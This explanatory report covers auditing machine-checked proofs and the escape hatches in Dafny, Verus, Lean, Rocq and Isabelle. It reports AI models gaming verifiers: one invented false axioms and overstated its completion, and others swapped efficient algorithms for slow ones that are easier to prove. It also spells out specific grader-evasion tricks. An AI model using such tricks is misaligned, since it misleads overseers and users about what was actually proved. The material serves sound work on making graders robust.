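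If a grader detects new markers only by comparing totals, a model can evade it by deleting a harmless `assume` and adding a harmful one elsewhere. Comparing names also fails, because a model can keep the name of an existing axiom and strengthen its conclusion. It is safer to compare each marker together with the full statement it makes Verus accept, and to count a change to either as a new assumption.

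The rule doesn't cover assumptions that came with the task. If the task includes a contract like `Find`'s, which no function can satisfy for some inputs, a model can exploit it without adding a marker. Whoever sets the task has to check those assumptions for contradictions beforehand.

### Built-in audits

The `dafny audit` command lists the assumptions in a Dafny program. It reports `assume` statements, the attributes `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`, external code with a contract, declarations with postconditions but no body, and loops and `forall` statements without bodies. Because it works on the parsed program, it can detect a missing body, which a text search cannot.

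`dafny audit` can also compare its report with a saved one and fail if they differ, so a grader can use it to apply the net-new rule. Without that comparison, the command normally returns a success exit code even if it finds assumptions, so a grader that checks only the exit code would accept all of them.

The audit does not run the solver, so it cannot determine whether an assumption is true or whether two assumptions contradict each other. It also does not report impossible preconditions, because preconditions are an ordinary part of a contract.

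Included files can also hide unproved assumptions, because Dafny by default verifies only the files named on the command line. Suppose a model puts a false lemma with an empty body in a second file and includes that file in the first. Dafny uses the lemma when it verifies the first file but never checks the lemma's proof. The audit doesn't flag the lemma, since it has a body and no suspicious attribute. The option `--verify-included-files` makes Dafny verify the included file too. The person running the grader should set such options, because a model that can edit the build script or project settings may be able to turn checks off.

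Verus has a `--no-cheating` option. The *Attributes* chapter of the official Verus guide mentions that it flags `assume` statements, but does not list the other constructs it rejects. Before relying on the option, a grader's author should run it on one small file for each row of the table above, and repeat this after every Verus update.

Verus's `-V check-safe-api` option also looks for assumptions about callers. A public function's precondition is one, because ordinary Rust code can call the function without meeting it. The option checks that a package is safe to use from any unverified code that avoids Rust's `unsafe` keyword. If the version of `below_threshold` with the impossible precondition were public, this check should flag it, simply because it has a precondition. The guide's remedy is a public wrapper that tests the condition at run time and calls the inner function only if it holds.

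A grader can also replace each `assume` with `assert` and verify the code again. An old Dafny option, `/noCheating:1`, treated every assumption as an assertion, according to a manual page on linuxmanpag.es. If the assertion passes, the `assume` was unnecessary because the solver could prove the fact. If it fails, the fact may be false or just hard to prove.

No proof is available for external code, but Dafny can test its contracts while the program runs, using the `--test-assumptions` option. These tests only find violations on inputs that someone tries.

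### Assumptions that stay by design

Banning every escape hatch would rule out most useful verified software, since no project verifies everything it calls. The guide's example is a function that reads a list element without checking that the position is valid. The function needs `external_body` because its body uses an operation that is assumed correct in Verus without proof. Its precondition requires a valid position, so verified callers can skip the run-time check.

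The Rust library curve25519-dalek shows how to keep some assumptions and still reject new ones. It provides elliptic-curve cryptography for the messaging app Signal, among others. Three people had already verified the library in Verus over five months when a system called CryptoProver wrote a new proof, described in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026). The library contains lemmas whose names start with `axiom_` and whose proofs consist of `admit()`. These lemmas are meant to stay, and they state, for example, properties of the number system that the cryptography uses.

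In an early experiment, the researchers replaced the existing proofs with `admit()`, which left 1,178 gaps for the model to fill. The prompt prohibited new axioms, but no program enforced this. The model reported completing 97.1% of the work. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs depended on axioms it had invented and that another five broke proofs in other modules.

Ten of the eleven invented axioms are false for some inputs. All eleven have the same flaw as `all_below`, because the conclusion describes a value that the preconditions do not connect to the inputs. The most extreme, `lemma_ristretto_compress_correct`, has no precondition and states that any sequence of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Its name describes what the project needed to prove, so a reviewer who read only the names would probably have approved it.

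Sun and colleagues first asked the model to prove the eleven axioms as written, and it failed on all of them. They then restated each property so that the outputs depended on the inputs, and in fresh sessions the model proved all eleven for $45. The model could therefore write genuine proofs, and the researchers attribute the invented axioms to very long sessions in which its work deteriorated. A program had enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change, and that rule held in all 451 rounds of the experiment.

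CryptoProver now runs eight mechanical checks after each round. Three of them deal with assumptions:

- The number of `admit()` calls outside the `axiom_` lemmas must fall.
- No lemma may have a new name that starts with `axiom_`.
- The number of `assume` statements and `external_body` attributes must not rise.

The first two checks depend on each other. A model could hide an `admit()` from the first check by giving its lemma the privileged prefix, but the second check would then reject the new name. The second check compares only names, so the researchers also freeze the files that contain the axioms.

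The published definitions still seem to miss a lemma declared with `axiom fn` under an ordinary name, because it contains no `admit()`, `assume` or `external_body` and its name is not on the watched list. Sun and colleagues do not report a model doing this, and they acknowledge that their checks cover only the bypasses they anticipated.

In the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 wrote both the internal specifications and the proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The model added no assumptions of its own, but the result still contained 48 axioms from the original library, so a grader that banned `admit` would have rejected it.

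Some `admit()` calls in a finished project mark unfinished proofs rather than deliberate assumptions. The human-written proof of curve25519-dalek that the researchers used for comparison still had eight unproved obligations. The model proved five of them in a separate experiment where it only had to fill in proofs. A search for `admit()` finds both unfinished proofs and permanent axioms, so a project needs a convention, such as the `axiom_` prefix, to distinguish them.

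### Why counting assumptions can mislead

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) aim to reduce the number of assumptions in verified code for doubly linked lists, in which every item points to both of its neighbours. These lists are hard to verify because changing one link can affect whether the whole list is valid.

The researchers first wrote proofs themselves, then worked with Claude interactively, and finally gave several models written instructions. The table shows what each attempt left unproved. The first seven attempts concern a list that stores its items in an array. The last two concern Rust's standard list and a list built on the SlotMap library.

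| Attempt | `assume` statements | Axioms |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, weak contracts | 9 | 3 |
| By hand, one central property | 6 | 2 |
| With Claude, interactively | 11 | not given |
| Instructions, Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 |
| Instructions, Claude 4.8, first run | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions, Claude 4.8, second run | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions, Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 |
| Instructions, Claude 4.6, standard list | 0 | 8 |
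| Instructions, Claude 4.6, SlotMap list | 0 | 8 |

The second attempt has fewer assumptions than the first, but it covers only four functions instead of eight. Claude's interactive attempt covers all eight public operations and requires a list to satisfy twelve conditions at once. It began with 75 `assume` statements, and successive rounds of work removed 17, 44 and 3. The remaining 11 all concern the same missing step, showing that following a number of links reaches the item at that position, so a reviewer can treat them as one open question.

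A single axiom can matter much more when it covers the code most likely to contain a mistake. In the array-based attempt by Claude 4.6, that code is the function `link`, which joins two neighbouring items and so builds the structure of the list. `link` is marked `external_body`, so Verus did not check its body.

The two versions with eight axioms have no `assume` statements, so a grader that searched only for `assume` would give both a perfect score. For the standard list, every operation that touches a pointer is an axiom. Antoneac and colleagues point out that this verification cannot reveal a bug in the list's code.

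The two runs with no assumptions of either kind still differed in usefulness. In one, the contracts specify which items the list contains and which come first and last, but barely constrain the order of the others. In the other, they specify the exact sequence after each operation. Telling the two apart would require a test for weak specifications.

The study describes single runs with different models and prompts, so it cannot show how much the instructions helped. Its scale for describing what remains unproved is still useful to a reviewer. The scale runs from no assumptions, through assumptions about a small isolated helper and then some of the operations that change the data, to assumptions about most or all of those operations. Unlike a count of assumptions, it reflects how much of the program they cover.

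### Writing down the trusted base

Once a grader has found the remaining assumptions, somebody has to decide whether to accept them. The reviewer needs the full statement of each assumption and a reason to believe it. A list of file names and line numbers is little help, and the full statement is necessary because a name like `lemma_ristretto_compress_correct` can be misleading.

Such a list could look like this for a project with three functions from the Verus guide and the version of `below_threshold` that contains an `assume`.

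| Assumption | Construct | Reason for trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `swap(a, b)` exchanges the values of `a` and `b` | `assume_specification` | Documented behaviour of Rust's standard library | Keep |
| `index(i)` returns element `i` if `i` is less than the length | `external_body` | Code review and tests | Keep |
| `fib_impl(n)` returns the `n`-th Fibonacci number if it fits in 64 bits | `external_body` | Tests of all 94 allowed inputs | Replace with a proof |
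| After the loop, every element of `l` is below `t` | `assume` | None | Remove before release |

The Fibonacci function is correct, but it lacks the loop invariant that Verus needs. Since Fibonacci numbers grow quickly, only the inputs from 0 to 93 meet the precondition, and a test can try them all. Few assumptions are this easy to test completely. The last row lists no reason to trust the assumption because nobody has offered one, and one line of loop invariant would make the assumption unnecessary.

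The list should show what kind of evidence supports each entry. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, written for users of its Jolt software, uses four words with fixed meanings. "Proven" means that a proof assistant derived the claim, and "checked" means that a tool compared two artifacts. "Tested" means that a program tried selected examples, so even a million random multiplications would count only as testing. "Trusted" means that the claim assumes a component works.

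Tests matter most for the trusted entries. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts* points out that only testing exercises the body of an `external_body` function. In HAMR, a toolkit for building embedded systems, these functions include the layer that connects verified code to the rest of the system.

Some assumptions have no marker in the source code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which describes the proofs of a verified operating-system kernel, separates two of these from its main list. They are that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. A Verus project similarly assumes that the solver and Verus itself are correct. A project's list of assumptions should also name properties that its contracts do not cover. For example, Sun and colleagues note that their proof of curve25519-dalek does not show that the code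 always takes the same time to run, and differences in timing can leak a secret key.

The easiest way to keep the list accurate is to store the reason for each assumption next to it. In Verus, the `proof_note` attribute can attach the reason to an `assume`, and the error message includes it when `--no-cheating` flags the statement. VeriBetrFS marks trusted files by their extension, which serves a similar purpose for whole files. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan describes how his company Cryspen, which publishes verified cryptographic code, began revising its website and code repositories to document its guarantees more precisely.

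Assumptions about code that does not exist yet need a different kind of entry, one that tells future users what their own code must guarantee, because no test can cover that code now. In Rust, a trait is a set of functions that many types can implement, and a Verus author can attach an unproved contract to a trait from another library. Verus then assumes that every implementation satisfies the contract, including those in packages that nobody has written.

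## Checking that verified code finishes

Partial correctness covers only the runs that finish, so a function that never returns can meet its contract without any unproved assumptions. Total correctness also requires the function to finish for every input the precondition allows.

According to Gobra's *Termination*, the Go verifier proves only partial correctness by default, which doesn't include termination. Dafny and Verus check termination by default, but an author can switch the check off for executable code.

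### Why an endless loop satisfies any postcondition

The standard rule for proving a loop partially correct is

$$\frac{\{I \wedge b\}\ C\ \{I\}}{\{I\}\ \text{while } b \text{ do } C\ \{I \wedge \neg b\}}$$

The claim below the line follows from the claim above it. If the body $C$ preserves the invariant $I$ whenever the loop condition $b$ holds, then after the loop $I$ still holds and $b$ does not.

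In an endless loop, $b$ is "true". If the invariant is also "true", the claim above the line holds for any body, because "true" holds after anything. The postcondition below the line becomes $\text{true} \wedge \neg\text{true}$, which is "false", and "false" implies every other postcondition.

Here is the earlier `Max` function with its strongest contract and an endless loop:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
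    ensures m >= a && m >= b && (m == a || m == b)
    decreases *
{
    m := 0;
    while true
        decreases *
    {
    }
}
```

Dafny accepts this function, and would accept it even with `ensures false`. Anyone who runs it will notice that it hangs. The problem is harder to notice when a function answers the easy inputs correctly and loops forever on the difficult ones. Such a function may pass a whole test suite, and its partial correctness proof has to cover only the easy inputs.

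### Termination measures

The two `decreases *` lines switch off Dafny's termination check. Without them, Dafny requires a termination measure, a quantity that gets smaller in every round and cannot get smaller forever. The company Diffblue credits the idea to the computer scientist Robert Floyd in its documentation of a C verifier.

Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification*, a set of course slides, gives the extra claim that the author has to prove about the loop body:

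$$\{I \wedge b \wedge v = x\}\ C\ \{v < x\}$$

Here $v$ is the measure, for example a natural number, and $x$ is its value at the start of the round. The empty loop in `Max` changes nothing, so no measure can satisfy this claim.

Dafny can often guess the measure, such as `n - i` for a loop that runs while `i < n`. Dafny's *Termination* explains that this value may drop below zero as long as the loop then stops. If `i` starts at 0 and grows by 5 while it is less than 11, the measure goes from 11 to 6, to 1, and then to −4, where the loop ends.

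For a recursive function, the measure must shrink with every call. It can also be a tuple, which Dafny compares by the first component that differs. The Ackermann function, a standard example, takes two arguments and always calls itself with either a smaller first argument or the same first argument and a smaller second one. The pair therefore shrinks with each call, even when the second argument grows.

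For some loops, a measure is very hard to find. One Dafny example is a loop that halves `n` if it is even, replaces it with `3n + 1` if it is odd, and stops at 1. Proving that this loop ends for every starting number means proving the Collatz conjecture, so the example uses `decreases *`.

The preferred form of recursion in proof assistants is structural recursion, in which each call receives a smaller part of an argument, such as a list without its first element. Rocq's guard check enforces this by inspecting the form of each recursive call. Lean tries structural recursion first. If that fails, it tries well-founded recursion, which uses a measure and a proof that the measure cannot decrease forever. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* gives a countdown function as an example. If the function matches its argument against the pattern `n' + 1` and calls itself on `n'`, the recursion is structural.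 If it instead tests whether `n` is zero and calls itself on `n - 1`, it does the same thing, but Lean requires a measure.

### Waiving the check for executable code

In Dafny, `decreases *` waives the termination check for a loop or method. A method that contains a `decreases *` loop or calls a `decreases *` method must also be declared `decreases *`. This rule applies all the way up the call chain, so a reviewer can usually find the waiver in the header of the method that users call.

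Traits, which declare methods for classes to implement, are an exception. Two documented Dafny attributes, `{:termination false}` and `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination`, let a class implement a trait from another module. In the documentation's example, a class's method calls a helper in the other module, and the helper calls the method again. Dafny can accept this endless recursion without `decreases *`. The documentation describes this as unsound, so a grader should treat both attributes as escape hatches.

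Verus's waiver is harder to trace. The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` switches off the check for a function, a module or a whole package. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes the check itself as a lint, a warning aid and not a guarantee, because it assumes that every called function finishes. The following code exploits that assumption:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
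fn hang()
    ensures false,
{
    loop {}
}

fn larger(a: i32, b: i32) -> (r: i32)
    ensures
        r >= a,
        r >= b,
{
    hang();
    0
}
```

`larger` has a sensible contract and no waiver of its own. Its proof succeeds because the contract of `hang` ensures "false". A search for `assume`, `admit` and `external_body` finds nothing in either function. In a similar Gobra example, a caller can assert any property after a call that never returns.

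A program that calls `larger` will hang, but it will never act on a wrong answer, which limits the damage. A hang may be tolerable in a calculator but dangerous in a brake controller.

Some programs, such as web servers, should run forever. A programmer can put the work for one request in a separate function and prove that this function finishes, so that only the outer loop needs a waiver from the termination check.

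### Why proofs need a stricter rule

Proof code never runs, so a lemma that calls itself forever does not make anything hang:

```
lemma Anything()
    ensures false
{
    Anything();
}
```

When Dafny checks the lemma's body, it assumes the contract of the lemma being called, which here is the same lemma. The proof is therefore circular, and only the termination check rejects it. If Dafny accepted it, any method could call `Anything` to prove any claim, and the finished program could run normally but return wrong answers.

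Dafny therefore does not allow `decreases *` on lemmas or other proof-only methods. It also forbids the clause on functions, because the verifier treats a function's definition as an equation, and a definition such as `f(n) = f(n) + 1` would imply that 0 equals 1. Verus also requires a measure for every recursive lemma and logical function. An author can limit the termination proof to certain inputs with a `when` clause, but Verus then leaves the function's value unspecified for all other inputs.

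| Waiver | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny: `decreases *` | Loops and compiled methods | No termination proof, and callers need the same mark |
| Verus: `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Executable code | No termination proof, and callers need no mark |
| Lean: `partial` | Functions whose return type has at least one value | The code runs, but the kernel knows nothing about its result |
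| Lean: `partial_fixpoint` | Certain forms of recursion | Proofs can use the defining equation, which may not determine a result |
| Lean: `unsafe` | Programs only | No theorem can refer to the function |
| Rocq: `Unset Guard Checking` | Recursive definitions, including proofs | A circular proof can establish "false" |
| F*: the effect `Dv` | Executable functions | The function may run forever, and proofs cannot call it |

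Lean's `partial` is safe for the logic because the function's return type must have a value. `False` has none, so a model cannot use `partial` to write a function that returns a proof of `False`. A model also gains little by marking a difficult function `partial`, because it can then prove almost nothing about the result. However, *Understanding partial*, an exchange started by Rossel (2021), illustrates that a function that calls a `partial` function does not itself have to be marked `partial`. To guarantee termination, a grader therefore has to check every function the code calls, directly or indirectly.

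With `partial_fixpoint`, a model can do more. Suppose a task asks for a function that finds the position of a list element with some property `p`:

```
def findIndex (xs : List Nat) (p : Nat → Bool) : Option Nat :=
  findIndex xs p
partial_fixpoint
```

A result of type `Option Nat` is either `some i` or `none`. In Lean's logic, a call of this kind that never ends equals `none`. If the specification requires only that element `i` has the property whenever the result is `some i`, this useless function satisfies it. The specification also has to rule out `none` whenever the list contains an element with the property.

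Rocq's switch is the most dangerous waiver in the table because it also applies to proofs. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (Boulier, 2019) added the switch and a command that shows whether the check is on. Coq's test file *bug_14317.v* includes a commented-out function that takes a number and produces a proof of "false" by calling itself. A grader should treat any theorem that depends on such a function as unproved.

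F* records in a function's type whether the function must finish on every input. The effect `Tot` means it must, and `Dv` means it may run forever. Since proofs can use only functions that finish, an endless loop in the program cannot make the logic inconsistent.

### Fuel counters

Authors can also satisfy the termination check by giving a function fuel, an extra number that drops by one with each call. When the fuel reaches zero, the function returns a default answer. This Lean function counts the rounds of the Collatz loop:

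```
def rounds : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, _ => 0
  | fuel + 1, n =>
    if n ≤ 1 then 0
    else 1 + rounds fuel (if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1)
```

Starting from 27, the loop takes 111 rounds. With 200 units of fuel the function returns 111, but with 100 units it returns 100, and nothing in the result shows that the fuel ran out. Returning an `Option` fixes this, because `none` can then mean "out of fuel".

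Fuel is a legitimate technique, but it becomes a shortcut if the specification exempts the case where fuel runs out, because a function that always starts with no fuel then satisfies it. Proving that some amount of fuel is enough for each input is not sufficient either, since the program may supply less. The theorem has to cover the amount the program actually passes. Until someone proves that, a grader can run the function with twice the fuel and check that the answers stay the same.

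### Code that finishes too late

A termination proof does not limit how long the code takes. The Ackermann function passes Dafny's termination check, but its value for the arguments 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Computing it by the definition would take at least as many steps as the value itself, far more than any computer could perform.

Slow code, unlike endless code, cannot make a false postcondition provable, though it can make a true one much easier to prove. If a loop provably ends, the verifier has to prove the postcondition for the code after it, even if the loop would run for centuries.

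The clearest case is an algorithm that models replaced in Vero, in a repository that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code implements the fast Hungarian algorithm in 409 lines, with a fuel-limited loop and 38 auxiliary definitions. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 at both effort levels and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with 164 lines that try every assignment and keep the one with the lowest cost.

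Each of the three proved all 19 specifications with the replacement and 12 with the original code. The seven failures all concerned the best possible assignment or bounds on its cost. Trying every candidate is easier to verify because the code almost repeats the specification, so the proof can go through the candidates one by one. A proof of the Hungarian algorithm needs an invariant that connects each step of the algorithm's bookkeeping to the final cost.

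For $n$ workers and $n$ jobs there are $n!$ assignments. Ten workers give about 3.6 million, which a computer can handle. Twenty give about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, which would take 77 years to check at a billion per second. The program would probably run out of memory first, because it builds the whole list. The Hungarian algorithm needs at most a few hundred thousand basic steps for twenty workers.

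A less extreme example is a library of sorted lists, where GPT-5.5 replaced binary search with a scan from the start. It proved all 49 specifications, compared with 24 for the original. In a list of a million items, binary search needs about 20 comparisons and the scan may need a million. But in two other repositories, models replaced hand-written code with the merge sort from Lean's standard library, which is efficient and comes with proofs.

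A specification can limit running time by counting steps in a proof-only variable and requiring the total to stay below a limit. Someone then has to check that the counter includes every time-consuming operation. Ye and colleagues note that the original projects behind Vero provide no model of running time on which to base such a limit.

### What to check

A grader should start by listing the waivers the submission adds to the task. For Dafny, it can look for `decreases *` in the headers of public methods and for the two trait attributes. For Verus, it has to search every package the code calls, because a waiver in a called function is not visible in the caller. In both languages, it should check external functions separately, since the verifier does not check that they finish.

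The measures are worth reading because they can show how many rounds a loop may run. A measure such as `n - i` limits the loop to `n` rounds, which is useful if each round is quick. A measure that starts at $2^{64}$ passes verification but allows the loop to run for centuries. A tuple does not by itself limit the number of rounds.

The grader should then run the code with a time limit at several input sizes, up to the largest expected in use. When the input doubles, a linear scan takes roughly twice as long, while trying every assignment soon becomes impractical. Small unit tests would miss this, because with five workers there are only 120 assignments to try.

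It is unclear how often models use endless loops to get past a verifier. The running-maxima function with an empty loop before its return statement shows that the trick is simple, but one example can't show how common it is. None of the cheating patterns that Ye and colleagues describe relies on an endless loop. This is weak evidence about other languages, because the trick is difficult in Lean, whereas a model can switch off the termination check in Dafny or Verus with a line or two.

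## Auditing the axioms behind a machine-checked proof

In Dafny and Verus, a grader has to search the source code for unproved assumptions. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle track unproved steps while they check proofs, so a grader can list the ones a particular theorem depends on. An axiom audit compares that list with an approved one.

### How a gap gets into the record

Lean fills the gap left by a `sorry` with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which counts as a proof of any statement. Authors can also declare their own axioms with the keyword `axiom`. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter warns. In the chapter's example, an author declares "false" as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 equals 5.

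In Rocq, the command `Admitted` gives up on a proof and declares its goal as an axiom, according to Coq's *Proof handling*. The command `Axiom` does this directly. An author can also hide the axiom behind a tactic, as in Debian's *admit.v*, a two-line file in the package for Rocq's standard library:

```
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := case proof_admitted.
```

After loading this file, an author can close any goal with `admit`, and the proof itself contains neither `Admitted` nor `Axiom`.

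In Isabelle, an oracle is code whose results the kernel accepts as theorems without proof, and `sorry` calls one. Isabelle allows `sorry` only in interactive work or with the option `quick_and_dirty` on, so a normal batch build rejects it. With the option on, Isabelle also skips some of its own routine proofs, so a theorem can depend on the same oracle even if its author never wrote `sorry`. A grader should therefore leave the option off.

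### What the listing commands print

Here is a small Lean file with a gap. The function `swap` exchanges the two halves of a pair, and the last theorem states that four swaps leave the first half unchanged:

```
def swap (p : Nat × Nat) : Nat × Nat := (p.2, p.1)

theorem swap_twice (p : Nat × Nat) : swap (swap p) = p := sorry

theorem swap_four (p : Nat × Nat) :
    swap (swap (swap (swap p))) = p :=
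  (swap_twice (swap (swap p))).trans (swap_twice p)

theorem first_kept (p : Nat × Nat) :
    (swap (swap (swap (swap p)))).1 = p.1 :=
  congrArg Prod.fst (swap_four p)

#print axioms first_kept
```

The proof of `first_kept` contains no `sorry`, but it uses `swap_four`, which uses the unproved `swap_twice`. Lean warns about the `sorry` only at `swap_twice`. In the editor, `first_kept` still gets the blue double check marks of a proved theorem, which don't reflect gaps in the theorems it uses. The `#print axioms` command on the last line of the file reveals the gap because it follows every dependency. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl` would close the gap, since `rfl` proves the equation by computing both sides.

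The table shows what the corresponding commands print in all three systems if somebody writes the same file in each.

| State of `swap_twice` | Lean: `#print axioms` | Rocq: `Print Assumptions` | Isabelle: `thm_oracles` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | `'first_kept' does not depend on any axioms` | `Closed under the global context` | `oracles:` with nothing below it |
| Gap | `'first_kept' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]` | `Axioms:` and the statement of `swap_twice` | `oracles:` and the oracle `skip_proof` |
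| Axiom | `'first_kept' depends on axioms: [swap_twice]` | `Axioms:` and the statement of `swap_twice` | `oracles:` with nothing below it |

Lean distinguishes a gap from a deliberate axiom but does not show where the gap is. Rocq shows the unproved statement but reports gaps and deliberate axioms the same way, because `Admitted` creates an ordinary axiom. Rocq's *vernacular commands* explains that the "closed" message means a theorem depends on neither.

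The last cell in the Isabelle column can mislead. The `thm_oracles` command, which wenzelm (2019) introduced in *added command 'thm_oracles'*, follows the full dependency graph but lists only oracles. According to Isabelle's documentation, an oracle is logically a kind of axiom, but the kernel tags only the use of oracles. An Isabelle grader therefore also has to search every theory the proof imports for `axiomatization`, the keyword that introduces axioms. A script that Kubota posted to check for `sorry` has the same limit, since it looks only for the oracle `Pure.skip_proof`.

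Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command also reports when a proof relies on certain checks being turned off. If an author turns off the check that recursive definitions terminate, the command reports that the function "is assumed to be guarded", as an example in Rocq's current manual shows. It also reports reliance on turning off two other checks, one that prevents paradoxical data types and one that prevents a type from containing all types.

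A hidden gap of this kind got into published results in 2025, when some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0. When a search command called `apply?` failed, Lean could insert `sorry` without printing a warning. The proofs appeared to compile cleanly, but `#print axioms` would have listed `sorryAx`. Niels Voss included the case in a list of earlier incidents in the discussion that Rute (2025) opened, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*.

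### Lean's three standard axioms

Many honest Lean proofs depend on axioms, because Lean's logic includes three:

- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, there is a way to pick one.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two elements, they become equal once the relation is used to group elements together.

Ordinary proof automation can use these axioms without the author requesting them. The Lean manual gives an example of a function that returns the next odd number along with a proof that the number is odd. An automatic tactic makes that proof depend on all three axioms. The function still compiles and runs, because Lean generates no code for proofs.

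The usual rule for Lean is therefore to accept these three axioms and reject all others. After the build succeeds, Vero's grader runs `#print axioms` on every scored theorem. If the output lists `sorryAx`, the specification counts as unproved. If the output lists any other axiom outside the three, the grader rejects the proof. The people who prepare a repository can approve additional axioms for it, and the published benchmark records them.

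### Proofs that run compiled code

Honest proofs most often fail this rule because they use the tactic `native_decide`. Some propositions come with a procedure that decides whether they are true. The tactic `decide` evaluates this procedure within the logic and the kernel checks the evaluation, which can be very slow for large computations. `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure, runs it as an ordinary program and, if the answer is "true", accepts the proposition through an axiom.

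The trusted base then includes the compiler. It also includes every function whose compiled version differs from its definition in the logic. Lean programmers write such replacements for speed, and Lean does not check that the two versions agree. This short file exploits that:

```
def always (_ : Nat) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by always]
def isSmall (n : Nat) : Bool := decide (n < 10)

theorem oops : isSmall 99 = true := by native_decide
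```

`isSmall 99` is false by its definition, and the kernel can confirm this. The compiled program runs `always` instead, so `native_decide` proves that `isSmall 99` is true. Any statement follows from this contradiction.

This can happen without anyone planting a wrong replacement. Voss's list includes several threads in which people proved "false" with `native_decide`, some by using compiler bugs, for example in 64-bit arithmetic. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that such a proof trusts an unlimited set of compiler extensions as well as the compiler itself. Carneiro therefore considered Lean's record of such uses "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" except for confirming that a proof contains none.

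The Lean Language Reference takes a milder position, treating native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, because the code they run is fixed and people have reviewed it. `bv_decide` proves facts about machine integers, which are important in software verification. It can use an external solver, but compiled Lean code checks the certificate the solver returns, so the user has to trust the checking code and not the solver. A grader that allows only the three standard axioms rejects these proofs too.

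Experts can also review individual uses by hand. The proofs that the company Harmonic announced for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed the uses and concluded that they were fine, though some of the computations produced run-time errors. This kind of review takes an expert's time, which isn't available when proofs are graded during a training run.

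### The 368 rejections in Vero

Ye and colleagues report how often the axiom check changed a result. Four model configurations attempted 2,705 specifications in two modes, which gives

$$2705 \times 4 \times 2 = 21640$$

outcomes. The axiom check rejected 368 of them, or 1.7%. Most of these proofs used `native_decide`.

The rejections cluster in repositories where a proof can go through a large but finite set of cases:

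| Repository | Rejected | Share of its outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| `base58` (text encoding) | 67 | 15.8% |
| `reedsolo` (error correction) | 53 | 13.8% |
| `sortedcontainers` (sorted lists) | 52 | 13.3% |
| `verified_bitmasks` (on-off flags) | 60 | 6.0% |
| The other 39 | 136 | 0.7% |

The 1.7% average is therefore a poor guide to any one repository. In `base58`, GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 25 of the 53 specifications in code-and-proof mode, and the axiom check rejected its proofs of the other 28. If the grader had allowed native evaluation and its later checks had found no other problem, this run would have solved the whole repository, raising GPT-5.5's total from 27 repositories to 28.

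One of the rejected steps is the lemma about the 58-character alphabet described earlier. Because the audit follows dependencies, one lemma proved this way disqualifies every specification that relies on it, which probably explains part of the 28.

Accepting the proof would be reasonable, because the lemma is true and anyone who runs the finished program has to trust the compiler anyway. But a compiler bug that lets a model prove "false", and then everything else, is a bigger problem than one that makes a single program misbehave. Ye and colleagues also object that such a proof does not generalise beyond the cases it enumerates, though that matters little for a lemma about exactly 58 characters.

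A rejected proof can often be repaired. With only 58 cases, `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel do the evaluation, might well be fast enough, although it can get stuck on some recursive definitions. When Ye and colleagues audited Vero's own specifications, three model-written proofs of defects failed the axiom check. They rebuilt each proof without the forbidden axiom, confirming that the defect was real. A grader should therefore report "true but not checked by the kernel" separately from a missing proof, at least where people will read the results.

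### How the list can change between releases

The same file can produce a different list under a newer version of Lean. Native evaluation is one example. Until Lean 4.28, every such proof depended on general axioms with fixed names, and the kernel called the compiled code. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that the tactic would instead run the computation and add a separate axiom for each result. For one test theorem, the list changed from

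```
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
 Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
```

to

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
 bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The change took effect in March 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026). A reviewer can now see which computation a proof relies on, which partly answers Carneiro's objection.

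A grader that searched the list only for `Lean.trustCompiler` would have started accepting every native proof at that point. The mistake was easy to make, because the 4.30 edition of the Lean Language Reference still gave that name as the one to look for. A grader that accepts only approved names rejects these proofs under either version. Ye and colleagues, for instance, refer to the axiom by its old name although they used Lean 4.29.1, but this does not affect their results.

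Since the change, it is harder for graders to permit native evaluation. They cannot list the new axiom names in advance, and a rule that accepts any name containing `_native` would also accept a false axiom that a model declared under such a name. The grader would have to read each axiom's statement and repeat the computation.

The second example involves no change to native evaluation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind a website's claims. It includes a demonstration file with a single theorem, proved in one line, which states that if the test `m % 2 == 0` succeeds for a natural number `m`, then `m % 2 = 0`.

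Lean 4.35.0 lists the axioms `propext` and `Quot.sound` for this theorem, and Lean 4.36.0 adds `Classical.choice`. The symbol `==` is a test that a program can run, while `=` is equality in the logic. The proof needs the fact that the two agree on natural numbers, and Lean searches its library for a proof of that fact. In 4.36.0 the search finds a different proof, which uses `Classical.choice`, but the meaning of the theorem hasn't changed.

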